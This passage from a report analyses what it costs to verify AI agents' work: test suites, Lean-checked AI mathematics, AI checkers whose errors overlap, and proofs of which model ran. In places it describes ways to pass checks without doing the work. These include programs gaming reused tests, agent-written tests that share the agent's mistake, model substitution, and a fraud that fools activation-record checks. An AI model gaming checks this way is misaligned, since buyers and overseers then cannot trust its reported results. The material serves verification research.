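Now suppose the agent spends the same 20 cents on answers to research questions, such as who makes a certain valve or which ports will close for a holiday. A $30 suite can still test things common to all the answers, such as whether the links work and the dates exist. But someone also has to work out what would make each answer right, which costs $1 a question no matter how many questions there are.

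| Number of tasks | Cost ratio, invoice programs | Cost ratio, research questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 20 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 5.1 |

The ratio stays above 5 no matter how many questions the agent asks. A large buyer with varied needs can be in the same position as a small one, because n counts only the tasks that share a test.

When tests are reused, a seller can also learn to pass them without doing the work properly. A program that swaps the supplier's name with the wholesaler's would satisfy every rule above, and a seller who noticed would have no reason to fix it. The buyer has to keep adding tests and repairing old ones, so S is rarely a single payment.

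### The test case of mathematics in 2026

Mathematics meets Wei's first condition better than almost any other field. In 2026, AI models produced new mathematical results much faster than people could read them, though a few took almost no effort to check.

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another using polynomials. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or squeezes space around each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a map in three variables that breaks the rule. It came from work by Claude Fable, an AI model made by Anthropic, after Akhil Mathew had put the question to it. The map sends (x, y, z) to the three numbers

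(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The check has two steps. A short calculation shows that the determinant is −2 at every point. Substitution then shows that (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all land on (−1/4, 0, 0). The map cannot be undone, because the result alone is not enough to tell which of the three points it came from.

In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao calls checking the map "an extremely quick verification" but thinks brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. A typical map of this kind would have to satisfy about 1,300 equations at once, with far fewer coefficients to adjust. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) contains a machine-checked verification dated the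 same day as the announcement.

Other counterexamples are much harder to check. In early December OpenAI released a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains for general readers. The conjecture is that any space with the same topology as the four-dimensional sphere also matches it smoothly, without creases or sudden turns. A single exception would disprove it, but confirming that a space is an exception means ruling out every possible smooth match, which can't be done by substituting a few numbers. OpenAI therefore included a proof that a computer could check.

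### What a proof checker settles

OpenAI wrote that proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Without such a check, a long proof is more like Wei's essay. When OpenAI published its attempts at a set of research problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026), it acknowledged that their correctness was "hard to establish without expert review". The mathematician Daniel Litt says in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that AI models together solved perhaps eight of those problems and also produced thousands of pages of garbage. The models may make a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation, where a reader is likely to miss it.

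On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. If a specialist needed only a week to check each manuscript, checking them all would take one person nearly 14 years. About 45% came with code in the Lean language, according to the Xena Project's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

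The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts, none of which had Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which broke one manuscript's argument and a construction the other two relied on. A kernel reliably catches such errors, and catching one early also protects later work that would have relied on the faulty result. Three withdrawals out of 722 don't give the error rate, because specialists had barely begun to read the rest.

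Running the kernel takes little time. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that one of Lean's checkers can check Mathlib, the language's main library of 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds. Very large proofs need more computing power. When the Xena Project post's author examined Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem at the company's request, his own computer ran out of memory, and he had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores. Kernels can also contain bugs, and de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) describes one that let through a false disproof of a famous conjecture in July.

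A more common problem is that the kernel checks the statement written in Lean, which may not be the one the author meant. The Xena Project gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean produces a false statement, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Trying to prove it would expose the mistake, since a false statement has no valid proof. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous, because the kernel accepts its proof. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by noze, describes such a theorem as "true and off target".

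Among the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Xena Project counts around 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main result. One manuscript claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, but a buyer who paid for any manuscript with a passing check would have paid for all 38. The website behind Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* found the same problem in its own work. Six kernels accepted all 26 of its Lean files, yet 13 statements on its pages went beyond what the files proved.

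The written argument may also differ from the formal one. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up. It finds that the two versions don't correspond, and proves that correctly resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem.

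Both findings have limits. The general result is about all possible texts, just as the halting problem is about all possible programs, and it doesn't rule out a specialist reading a particular statement correctly. If the formal statement is the intended one, a formal proof establishes the theorem even when the manuscript uses a different method. GeekRadar notes that in the Poincaré case, the Lean proof and the lead manuscript use different methods, and that the Lean proof shows that an exotic sphere exists but not that there are infinitely many, as the manuscripts claim. A reader who only wants to know whether the conjecture is false can rely on the Lean proof, but one who wants to build on the manuscript's method still has to check the manuscript.

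People therefore only have to read the statement and the definitions it uses. How long this takes depends mostly on how many of those definitions others have already checked. Experts have reviewed the definitions in Mathlib, so a statement that uses only those may fit on a few lines. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, currently needs over 10,000 further lines because Mathlib lacks some of the concepts. The essential definitions for a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups take up about 5,600 lines. The Xena Project post says its writer had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of them carefully.

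Learning to read such statements also takes time up front. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says that about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check confidently that AI models had translated his papers correctly. That would be half an hour of training per paper for someone who checks 20 papers, but ten hours for someone who checks only one, in addition to the time spent reading each statement.

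## Whether AI checkers make checking cheap

Agents that work cheaply should also be able to check work cheaply. If a model can write an invoice program for 20 cents, it can presumably write the tests too, and the buyer no longer needs to pay a person to read the code. The software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) makes this argument in *Agentic Verification*, writing that "Agents make checking cheap." Tests, specifications and trial runs of the whole product used to be the expensive part of good code, and a developer can now ask an agent for them. The agent writes a change, runs the checks, reads the results and tries again until everything passes. A person is still responsible for the product, but reviews evidence instead of every line of code.

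This argument mostly concerns the set-up cost in the formula for checking cost. The wholesaler's test suite cost $30, so testing became cheaper overall than the programs only after 158 purchases. If an agent can write the suite for $1, it would take only six purchases. For a buyer of ten programs, the ratio of checking cost to program cost would fall from 15 to 0.55.

Catalini and colleagues warn that AI systems can share blind spots, so using AI to check AI "manufactures false confidence". Osmani concedes part of this, warning that a test can pass while the feature is broken, because the agent and the test "share a misunderstanding". Suppose an agent reads the date 03/04/2026 on a British invoice as 4 March instead of 3 April. If the same agent writes the tests, it will set 4 March as the correct answer there too, and the program will pass every time.

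Osmani recommends stating a rule and having a tool try to break it with thousands of generated inputs. The rule might be that converting an invoice and converting it back returns the original. That test would miss the misread date if both conversions made the same mistake. He also recommends comparing a new program with the system it replaces, which would expose the mistake because the old system didn't get its date from the agent.

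### What a model-based check costs in computing

When a problem has a short answer, a simple alternative to checking is to have a model solve it many times and take the most common answer. In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) asked whether a fixed amount of computing is better used for these extra attempts or for checks.

Their main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, on 128 high-school competition problems from the MATH dataset. The model wrote up to 256 solutions to each problem. The researchers had trained a copy of the model to check solutions, using sample checks by GPT-4o, a stronger model that could see the correct solutions. This copy reasoned through each solution step by step and gave a verdict, up to 32 times per solution. The system then chose the solution with the best average verdict.

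Earlier comparisons had counted only the solutions, which made checking look efficient. With 32 checks on each solution, the checker matched voting with a quarter as many solutions. But the checks use computing too. When the same model does both jobs, the total is proportional to

compute = N × (1 + λk)

where N is the number of solutions, k is the number of checks on each, and λ is the length of a check divided by the length of a solution. Here λ was 2, because the checks could run to twice the length of the solutions. A solution with 32 checks therefore costs 65 times as much as a solution alone, and a quarter as many solutions still take about 16 times the computing. When Singhi and colleagues compared different combinations at equal compute, the checker needed 8 times as much as voting to match it, and 128 times as much to beat it by 3.8%.

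In this report's terms, λ is the cost of a single check relative to the cost of doing the work, excluding set-up, delay and false alarms. Having this model check an answer once cost up to twice as much as having it solve the problem.

Other models and harder problems gave the same pattern with different multiples:

| Model (solver and checker) | Problems | Compute to match voting | Compute to beat voting | Gain |
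|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to check | MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, trained to check | MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no extra training | MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, no extra training | AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to check | AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | nearly double |

Checking beat voting only at large budgets. In the main experiment, voting stopped improving at about 128 solutions, so the best use for any leftover computing was checks. The checks helped most on hard problems, where the correct answer may turn up only a few times and lose the vote. Even at large budgets, most of the work went into producing more solutions. A tenfold increase in the budget called for about 3.7 times as many solutions, but only 2.5 times as many checks on each.

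These models were small by the standards of late 2026. The experiments also suggested that the result would not last, since training the model to check reduced the compute it needed by a factor of up to 16.

Later in 2025, Garg, Tekin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter checker to read two solutions together and rate each from 0 to 10 (*Calibrated Reasoning*, 2025). Their system produces more solutions only if the checker rates both as wrong. It matched or beat the accuracy of voting, and in the best cases used a third as many tokens (the words and fragments of words that a model processes). Most of the saving comes from being able to stop after two solutions, whereas voting needs the full set. The checker also learned to reject pairs of identical wrong answers, which a vote would accept. But the researchers trained it only on problems that a program can reliably mark, and left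 out proofs, open-ended questions and anything ambiguous.

In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, November 2026), a checker assesses each step of a solution as the generator proposes it. The checker estimates whether the step is correct and whether it is likely to lead to the right answer. The system is more likely to accept steps with high scores, and it asks for up to five proposals before it has to choose one. It writes several solutions this way and then takes a vote. Average accuracy was higher than with ordinary voting, and the generator wrote fewer tokens.

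Generating fewer tokens doesn't necessarily reduce total computing. In Fadeeva and colleagues' main experiments, a 7-billion-parameter checker read the work of a 1.5-billion-parameter generator. Computing per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so reading a step took nearly five times as much computing as writing it. Counting only generated tokens leaves this out, much like the omission that Singhi and colleagues found in earlier work. Fadeeva and colleagues also tested a checker with only about 20 million parameters, which reads the generator's internal signals and would avoid most of this computing.

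On problems with one short answer, a good checker can now cost less than solving the problem repeatedly. Voting among repeated attempts isn't an option for an essay or a product page, because no two versions will match. The alternative there is a human reader, and the AI checker is far cheaper, as it was for the translations that Popov and colleagues tested. For most purchases, the errors an AI checker misses will therefore matter more than its price.

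### When the checker misses the same errors

Suppose 10% of outputs are wrong and a checker misses 20% of those, so 2% of all outputs are wrong and get through. Adding a second checker with the same miss rate cuts this to 0.4% if its misses are independent of the first checker's. If it misses exactly the same errors, the figure stays at 2%, and the buyer pays for a second check that catches no additional errors.

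Most real pairs of checkers fall somewhere between these extremes. For the earlier 10-cent task with $10 at stake, and leaving out false alarms, the other checker is worth this much:

| Share of the remaining errors that the added checker also misses | Wrong outputs that get through | Most the added check is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent) | 0.4% | 16 cents |
| 50% | 1.0% | 10 cents |
| 80% | 1.6% | 4 cents |
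| 100% | 2.0% | nothing |

The same overlap between the checker and the producer does more harm, because it can mislead the buyer about the detection rate. If 10% of the producer's outputs are wrong, a buyer might plant errors in good work, see the checker catch 80% of them, and conclude that 2% of all outputs are wrong but pass the check. If the checker catches only 40% of the producer's actual errors, the true figure is 6%.

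Catalini and colleagues include shared failure modes in their model of the economy. The model uses τ to measure how closely agents' behaviour matches what people want, and τ settles at T/(T + D), where T is the human time spent on oversight and D is the pressure that makes behaviour drift. If T is nine times D, τ is 0.9. When checkers and producers share failure modes, the model multiplies D by a factor κ. With a κ of 6, τ falls to 0.6. In the earlier example of 1,000 units of work, of which people could verify 60%, the harm from unchecked work would rise from 40 units to 160. Firms might not notice, because their AI checkers would still approve as much work as before. The model describes how shared failure modes could cause this harm, but the paper assumes that κ is much larger than 1 and gives no evidence of its size.

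Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The 60% covers only questions that both models failed, so it doesn't measure how often an AI checker would miss an error. Still, it means a buyer who gets the same answer from two agents can't treat their agreement as proof.

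The translation figures from Popov and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much checkers' misses overlap. One model call missed 25% of the severe errors. Two equally good checkers with independent misses would together have missed about 6%, but the combination of several models missed 18%. Part of the gap may come from how the combination settled disagreements, since it may have dropped correct flags that only one model raised. Even so, the extra models caught far fewer additional errors than they would have if their misses had been independent. The overlap may be larger among agents that work together, since errors can spread from one to another.

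Buying the checker from a different company is therefore weak protection. It helps more to give the checker something that the producer's mistake could not have affected, such as the old invoice system in the date example.

### Judging work that has no test

Research proposals have to be judged before anyone runs an experiment, so a checker has no results to go on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell good proposals for AI safety research from weaker ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

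The experts found this hard too. Before the discussions, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals they preferred only 53% of the time, little better than chance. After the discussions, agreement was 68% for judgements that a researcher had made with strong confidence. For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimate that other experts would agree with those preferences 77% of the time.

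Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models tested, at 60%, and the lowest score was about 41%. On 92 pairs, a model that only guessed would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts. Fable 5 is at the edge of that range, and all the other models, including Opus 5, one of the newest tested, are inside it. With 19 models, one score at the edge is not very surprising. Fable 5's improvement from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer is some evidence that it was not just guessing, but none of the other models improved consistently.

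The researchers also found two reasons for the poor scores. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also overrated proposals that stuck closely to the question they were written to answer, although the instructions warned against this. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy on pairs written for the same question rose by 17 points, but there were only 18 such pairs.

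These scores are limited evidence. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the experts spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that Fable 5 used few tokens and apparently could not search the web. Both the experts and the model may have had too little information to judge the proposals well. The benchmark also measures agreement with experts, not whether a proposal would have worked, so a model could in principle lose points for a correct judgment. But a buyer who wants a cheap substitute for an expert's opinion needs that agreement, and so far the models don't provide it.

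### What changes when the checker can run a test

Models barely beat chance in *TASTE*, but they do much better at a related task where experiments show whether an idea works. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test designed an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it and reported the result, and the model used that result to plan the next experiment. *TasteVal* measured how much computing the experiments needed to reach a given score. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much as the best human expert on each task, and each run cost about a thirtieth as much. The size of its lead over the experts is uncertain because there were only eight tasks (the 95% range is 1.15 to 4.37 times).

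The two benchmarks tested different skills and mostly different models, so they don't form a controlled comparison. But the most likely explanation for the gap is that a model in *TasteVal* doesn't have to know in advance which idea is good, because it can try one and look at the score. Researchers at Anthropic relied on the same kind of feedback when they had agents search for ways to correct faults in AI models. An agent proposed a method, trained a model with it for about half an hour on one specialised chip, and used a benchmark to measure whether the fault had shrunk.

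Such tests cost far more than asking a model for its opinion. *TasteVal* allowed each attempt up to 40 hours on a high-end chip. That can be a small expense relative to the cost of a research project, but it would be absurd for checking a one-cent paragraph. AI mainly saves the human time spent designing the test, running it and reading the result. If the test itself needs a lot of computing or months of waiting, the check remains expensive or slow.

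Catalini and colleagues make a similar distinction, although they are pessimistic about AI checkers in general. They consider new mathematical proofs and predictions of protein structure safe to hand to machines, because people can confirm the answer without understanding how the machine found it. Their contrasting example is thalidomide, a drug that chemists could make before biologists could verify its long-term side effects. Having more AI reviewers read the same chemistry in 1957 would not have provided any more data about those effects.

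Among the small jobs that agents buy, AI makes it cheap to check converted invoices, runnable code, numerical answers and claims whose source the checker can open. Translation is less certain. Models find many severe errors at a small fraction of an expert's price, but different models miss some of the same errors, so adding more models helps less than it seems to. A model will also give a verdict for a cent on a choice between research proposals, or on a strategy that will take years to play out. If that verdict is little better than a coin toss, it is worth almost nothing under the break-even rule, and a lower price doesn't help.

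## The cost of proving that a computation ran as claimed

A seller saves money by secretly swapping in a smaller model or by quantising the advertised one. Quantising stores the model's numbers at lower precision (4 bits instead of 16, say), so the model runs on cheaper hardware but loses some accuracy.

A computation can differ from what was claimed without any fraud. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that for weeks kept its service from choosing the most likely next token, so that some English prompts got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters. The paper also cites tests of companies that serve Kimi K2, a model with public weights (the numbers it learned in training). By a rough measure of tool use, some companies' versions were only 61–72% similar to the original.

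A buyer who wants to know which computation ran can have the model run again, rely on a chip that certifies the code, compare traces of the model's internal values, or demand a mathematical proof.

### Running the model again

With re-execution, the buyer pays someone it trusts to run the same model on the same input and compare the results. That person needs the weights, which only the developer has if the model is closed. They also need the exact input, which usually includes instructions that the translation agent added and may want to keep secret.

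The second run takes less computing than the first because a model writes one token at a time but can read a finished text all at once. Karvonen and colleagues put reading at three to five times faster than writing, so checking a reply takes roughly a fifth to a third of the computing that produced it. For a small buyer, the hardware is a bigger obstacle, since a very large model can occupy eight data-centre chips. The buyer could send the text to a company it trusts to run the model honestly, but it could then have bought the translation from that company instead.

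Even an honest re-run may not reproduce the original output, because rounding can make a sum depend on the order of its additions. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gets 1,000, because each 4 is lost to rounding. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,010. The order of additions inside a model depends partly on how many other customers' requests the server is handling, and one early difference can change the rest of a reply. In an experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, a large model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with its randomness turned off and gave 80 different replies.

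Special routines can make the additions run in the same order every time. A re-run of the same computation then matches bit for bit, so a single difference shows that something else ran. But the seller and the checker have to use the same software and the same type of chip, which competing sellers rarely do.

A buyer with nobody to trust can hire two sellers for the same job. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, give a procedure for the case where their answers differ. The two servers narrow down the point at which their records part by repeatedly halving the search, and a referee recomputes only that step. Among a billion steps, that takes about 30 rounds. The buyer pays for the work twice, so the cost ratio is at least 1, and one of the two servers has to be honest. (Re-running a random sample, with a deposit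 at stake, costs less.)

### Trusting the chip instead of the seller

Trusted hardware is a processor with a sealed area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains how the hardware signs a certificate of exactly which code is running inside. The customer can check the certificate before sending a prompt, and an auditor can compare it with a fingerprint of the published source code. The certificate covers only the code, so the code must also check the weights if the customer is to learn which model answered.

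With trusted hardware, the seller pays for suitable machines and the buyer only has to check a signature. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the method as fast. One system it cites records a model's intermediate values during fine-tuning (further training on new data) and re-runs a sample of the work in trusted hardware, which adds 11–36% to the cost of training.

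In exchange, the buyer has to trust the chip's maker and the design of the sealed area. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Nvidia's guarantee for its H100 chip excludes sophisticated physical attacks. This matters because the seller being checked often has the chip in its own building. A seller would have no reason to mount such an attack over a one-cent paragraph, but a government might. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty ways of monitoring and controlling AI in use and found none adequate against an operator with a state's resources.

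Few buyers use trusted hardware so far. Miller estimates that providers using it handle at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, processes daily.

### Comparing fingerprints

Karvonen and colleagues looked for a test that tolerates honest rounding but still catches a changed model. To choose a token, a model gives every candidate a score, adds random noise and picks the highest total. If the seller and the checker generate the noise from the same starting number, an honest seller has almost no freedom. The checker reads the reply with a trusted copy of the model, works out which token it would have picked at each position, and calculates

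gap = total for the checker's token − total for the seller's token

The gap is zero when the tokens match, as over 98% of them do when the seller is honest. Rounding might produce a small gap, such as between 12.31 and 12.30, whereas a different model produces more gaps and larger ones. Averaged over a batch of 300 tokens, or about two of the clinic's paragraphs, the gap is larger for a 4-bit copy than for the full model over 99.9% of the time. The test is weaker when the checker and the seller use different chips. For one model, the extra rounding noise made it hard to detect a slight increase in the seller's randomness setting.

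In another version of the test, the seller sends a compressed record of the model's internal values with each reply, and two tokens are enough to detect a 4-bit copy of the model. But the record shows only that the model could have processed the text, not that the model generated it. A seller could have a cheap model write the reply, run the finished text through the expensive model, and send a record that passes the test. This fraud could still be profitable because processing finished text costs much less than generating it.

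In both versions the checker has to run the model, so a check costs about as much as a re-run. Unlike exact comparison, both let the seller keep its own hardware and software, but they give a statistical answer instead of a definite one.

### Why proofs are expensive to produce and cheap to check

A zero-knowledge proof is a short piece of data showing that a stated computation gave a stated result, without revealing its private inputs. A seller could therefore keep its weights and instructions secret. The buyer would have to trust the mathematics and the software that implements it, but not the seller or a chip maker. Nearly all of the cost falls on the seller, who will presumably pass it on to the buyer.

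The seller first commits to the model's weights with a short fingerprint that ties the seller to one exact set of numbers. It then rewrites the model's calculations in a finite field, where whole numbers wrap around at a large prime, as hours wrap around at 12. AI chips are fast because they multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers in bulk. But many proof systems use numbers about 256 bits wide, and multiplying two of them takes many smaller operations, mostly on the slower parts of the chip. Newer systems use numbers of 31 to 64 bits.

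The proof also has to account for every intermediate value, which a model normally discards within moments. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, roughly 200 times the size of the model at 16 bits. The seller has to encode this data and compute fingerprints of it. In one test cited by Xia and colleagues, a fast server processor took 463 seconds to commit to and prove one set of 268 million numbers.

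If this data doesn't fit on the chip, the seller has to move it in and out. In Xia and colleagues' own measurements, these transfers took at most 8% of the proving time. Memory capacity was a bigger constraint than transfer time. A fine-tuning step for a 13-billion-parameter model needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte card has, but finished in 327 seconds on an 80-gigabyte card.

Checking is cheap because the buyer never repeats the calculation. Most of a model's work consists of long sums, and a method called sumcheck can confirm a sum without adding it up. Suppose the seller says that 1, 3, 4 and 10 add up to 18. The formula

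h(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3y + 4xy

gives those four numbers when x and y are each 0 or 1. The check goes as follows:

1. The seller adds up the cases y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the result, 5 + 8x. The buyer tries x = 0 and x = 1, gets 5 and 13, and confirms that they add up to 18.
2. The buyer picks a random x, say 7, which gives 61. The seller sends h(7, y) = 15 + 31y. The buyer tries y = 0 and y = 1, gets 15 and 46, and confirms that they add up to 61.
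3. The buyer picks a random y, say 5, which gives 170, and compares this with h(7, 5), which is also 170.

A seller who claimed a total of 19 would have to send a different line at the start, such as 5 + 9x. Two different lines meet at one point at most, and in a real proof x is picked at random from a huge number of values, so the false line almost certainly gives a wrong value (in this example, 68 instead of 61). The seller then has to defend that value in the next round. The seller's commitments supply the final figure. Doubling the length of the sum adds one round, so a sum of a billion terms takes the buyer about 30 short rounds, but the seller has to work through all billion terms.

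### What proofs cost in late 2026

Xia and colleagues collected published figures and timed several systems themselves. One system, zkLLM, takes just under 15 minutes to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, according to its developers. Another team reported that proving a fine-tuning step has an overhead of about 1,000 times the plain step, but Xia and colleagues measured 5,000 to 11,100 times when they ran that team's code.

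Some of this software isn't ready to protect buyers. In a test of reworked zkLLM code, a proof still passed after someone had changed the model's weights, a change that a buyer would want the proof to catch.

Their list also includes a much faster figure from Attestable, a start-up that reports proving 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100. No independent test has confirmed it. noze notes that the company called these results early, did not name its proof system, and as of August 2026 had released nothing outsiders could run.

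An open system has since reached a similar speed. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, built with university researchers and the firm StarkWare. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports about 110 tokens a second on one H100 for Llama 4 Maverick. That model has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token, and the prover can skip the rest. If Attestable's model uses all its parameters for every token, the two systems do about the same amount of work per second. This makes Attestable's figure believable but doesn't confirm it.

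| What the seller proves | Time to prove | Multiple of plain computing | Time to check | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model (GPT-2), 64 tokens | 148 seconds | about 1,560 | not given | Sanjaya and colleagues |
| One layer of a 7-billion-parameter model | 34–48 seconds | 249–341 | almost nothing | Xia and colleagues |
| One fine-tuning step, same size | 38–253 seconds | 5,000–11,100 | 12–40 seconds | Xia and colleagues |
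| FlashProve, 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | about 221 seconds | 72–94 | 17–21 seconds each | Anthropic |

The GPT-2 figure comes from *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026), which found that the usual method stopped getting faster beyond 16 processor threads. *zkComposer* splits the proof into parts that a machine can work on at the same time, which made proving up to 6.84 times faster. Even with that speedup, proving would still be more than 200 times slower than generating the text.

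FlashProve's set-up takes 39 minutes per model and covers about 16 million requests. All of the seller's customers share that cost, so a buyer with one small job pays almost none of it, unlike a buyer who needs its own test suite. But each proof adds 7 to 9 cents, a cost ratio of 7 to 9, if computing accounts for a tenth of the clinic's one-cent price and the seller proves 24 requests together. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, gives a speed of about 17 tokens a second for proving a request on its own, which makes it over six times as expensive per token. At that speed, a 1,024-token request, the longest the system allows, would take about a minute to prove.

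Anchuri and colleagues cut the seller's work from minutes to milliseconds by having the buyer check only a few of the calculations. The seller commits to all the model's internal values and reveals a few of them. The buyer picks a random output value and confirms that it follows from the model's real weights and the values that feed into it. The buyer then picks one of those values at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, back to the input. Starting from the output matters because, in their experiments, substituted models differed from the real one mainly in the late layers, and a check at a random place could easily miss the difference.

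The test caught every substitute that behaved very differently from the advertised model. It does not prove that each step was right, and a lightly quantised copy of the real model might well pass. The seller also loses some secrecy, because the revealed values disclose information about the model. The researchers tried several ways of forging the values and all failed, but they only conjecture that forgery is hard in general. They recommend the method for repeated purchases, where a dishonest seller faces many checks, and for sellers who would be penalised if caught.

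### What knowing the model is worth

A proof protects the buyer only from errors that a substitution would add. Its value is roughly

value of the proof = q × e × L

where q is the chance that the seller substitutes a model, e is the resulting increase in the error rate, and L is the loss from an accepted error. In the earlier tests of unofficial resellers, accuracy on medical questions fell from about 84% to about 37%, so e was 0.47. With $1 at stake and a 5% chance of substitution, a proof is worth about 2 cents, which is less than the 7 to 9 cents it would cost the clinic. If the chance is 46%, the share of endpoints that failed the resellers' test, it is worth about 22 cents. But a buyer that suspicious could go straight to the model's developer, which would usually cost far less than 70 times the computing.

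A proof also covers only the weights that the seller committed to. Xia and colleagues cite an attack in which the seller keeps the size and layout of a large model but chooses weights that make it do the work of a much smaller one. The proof is still valid because the seller committed to those weights. Someone the buyer trusts therefore has to confirm that the weights' fingerprint matches the advertised model.

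None of these methods tests whether an answer is correct, even when the model has the right weights. The genuine model got about 16% of those medical questions wrong, and a seller could have supplied a valid proof with every wrong answer.

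## Checking a sample instead of everything

A buyer with thousands of similar tasks can spend less by checking only some of them. The break-even rule counts only the errors that the checks themselves catch, so it treats a check that is worth its price on one task as worth it on all of them. Random checks also show how good the unchecked work is likely to be. And if sellers have something to lose and can't tell which tasks the buyer will check, the risk of being checked can keep them honest on every task.

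### Measuring the error rate

Suppose 1% of a seller's outputs are wrong and the buyer checks n of them at random. Each check has a 99% chance of finding good work, so the chance that all n are good is 0.99ⁿ. After 299 checks that chance is just under 5%. A buyer who finds no errors in 299 checks can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. For any error rate p, the number of clean checks required is

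n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For small error rates this is close to 3/p.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean checks required | Cost at $1 a check |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | $59 |
| 1% | 299 | $299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $2,995 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about $300,000 |

The formula doesn't include the total number of tasks, so the same 299 checks are enough for 10,000 tasks or 10 million, although a batch of about a thousand needs slightly fewer. At $1 a check, the sample adds 3 cents to the cost of each task in a batch of 10,000, and 0.003 cents in a batch of 10 million.

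The calculation assumes a perfect check. If the check catches only 80% of errors, the buyer needs 373 clean results. If it also rejects 10% of good work, it will flag about 30 of 299 good outputs, and someone must recheck those before the buyer can count the real errors. One real error in the sample raises the required number of checks from 299 to 473.

The error rate in the sample can settle whether to check everything. In the earlier example of a 10-cent task with $1 at stake, a check was worth about 3 cents per task if 5% of outputs were wrong and 0.2 cents if 1% were. A few hundred checks are usually enough to tell a seller with a 5% error rate from one with a 1% error rate.

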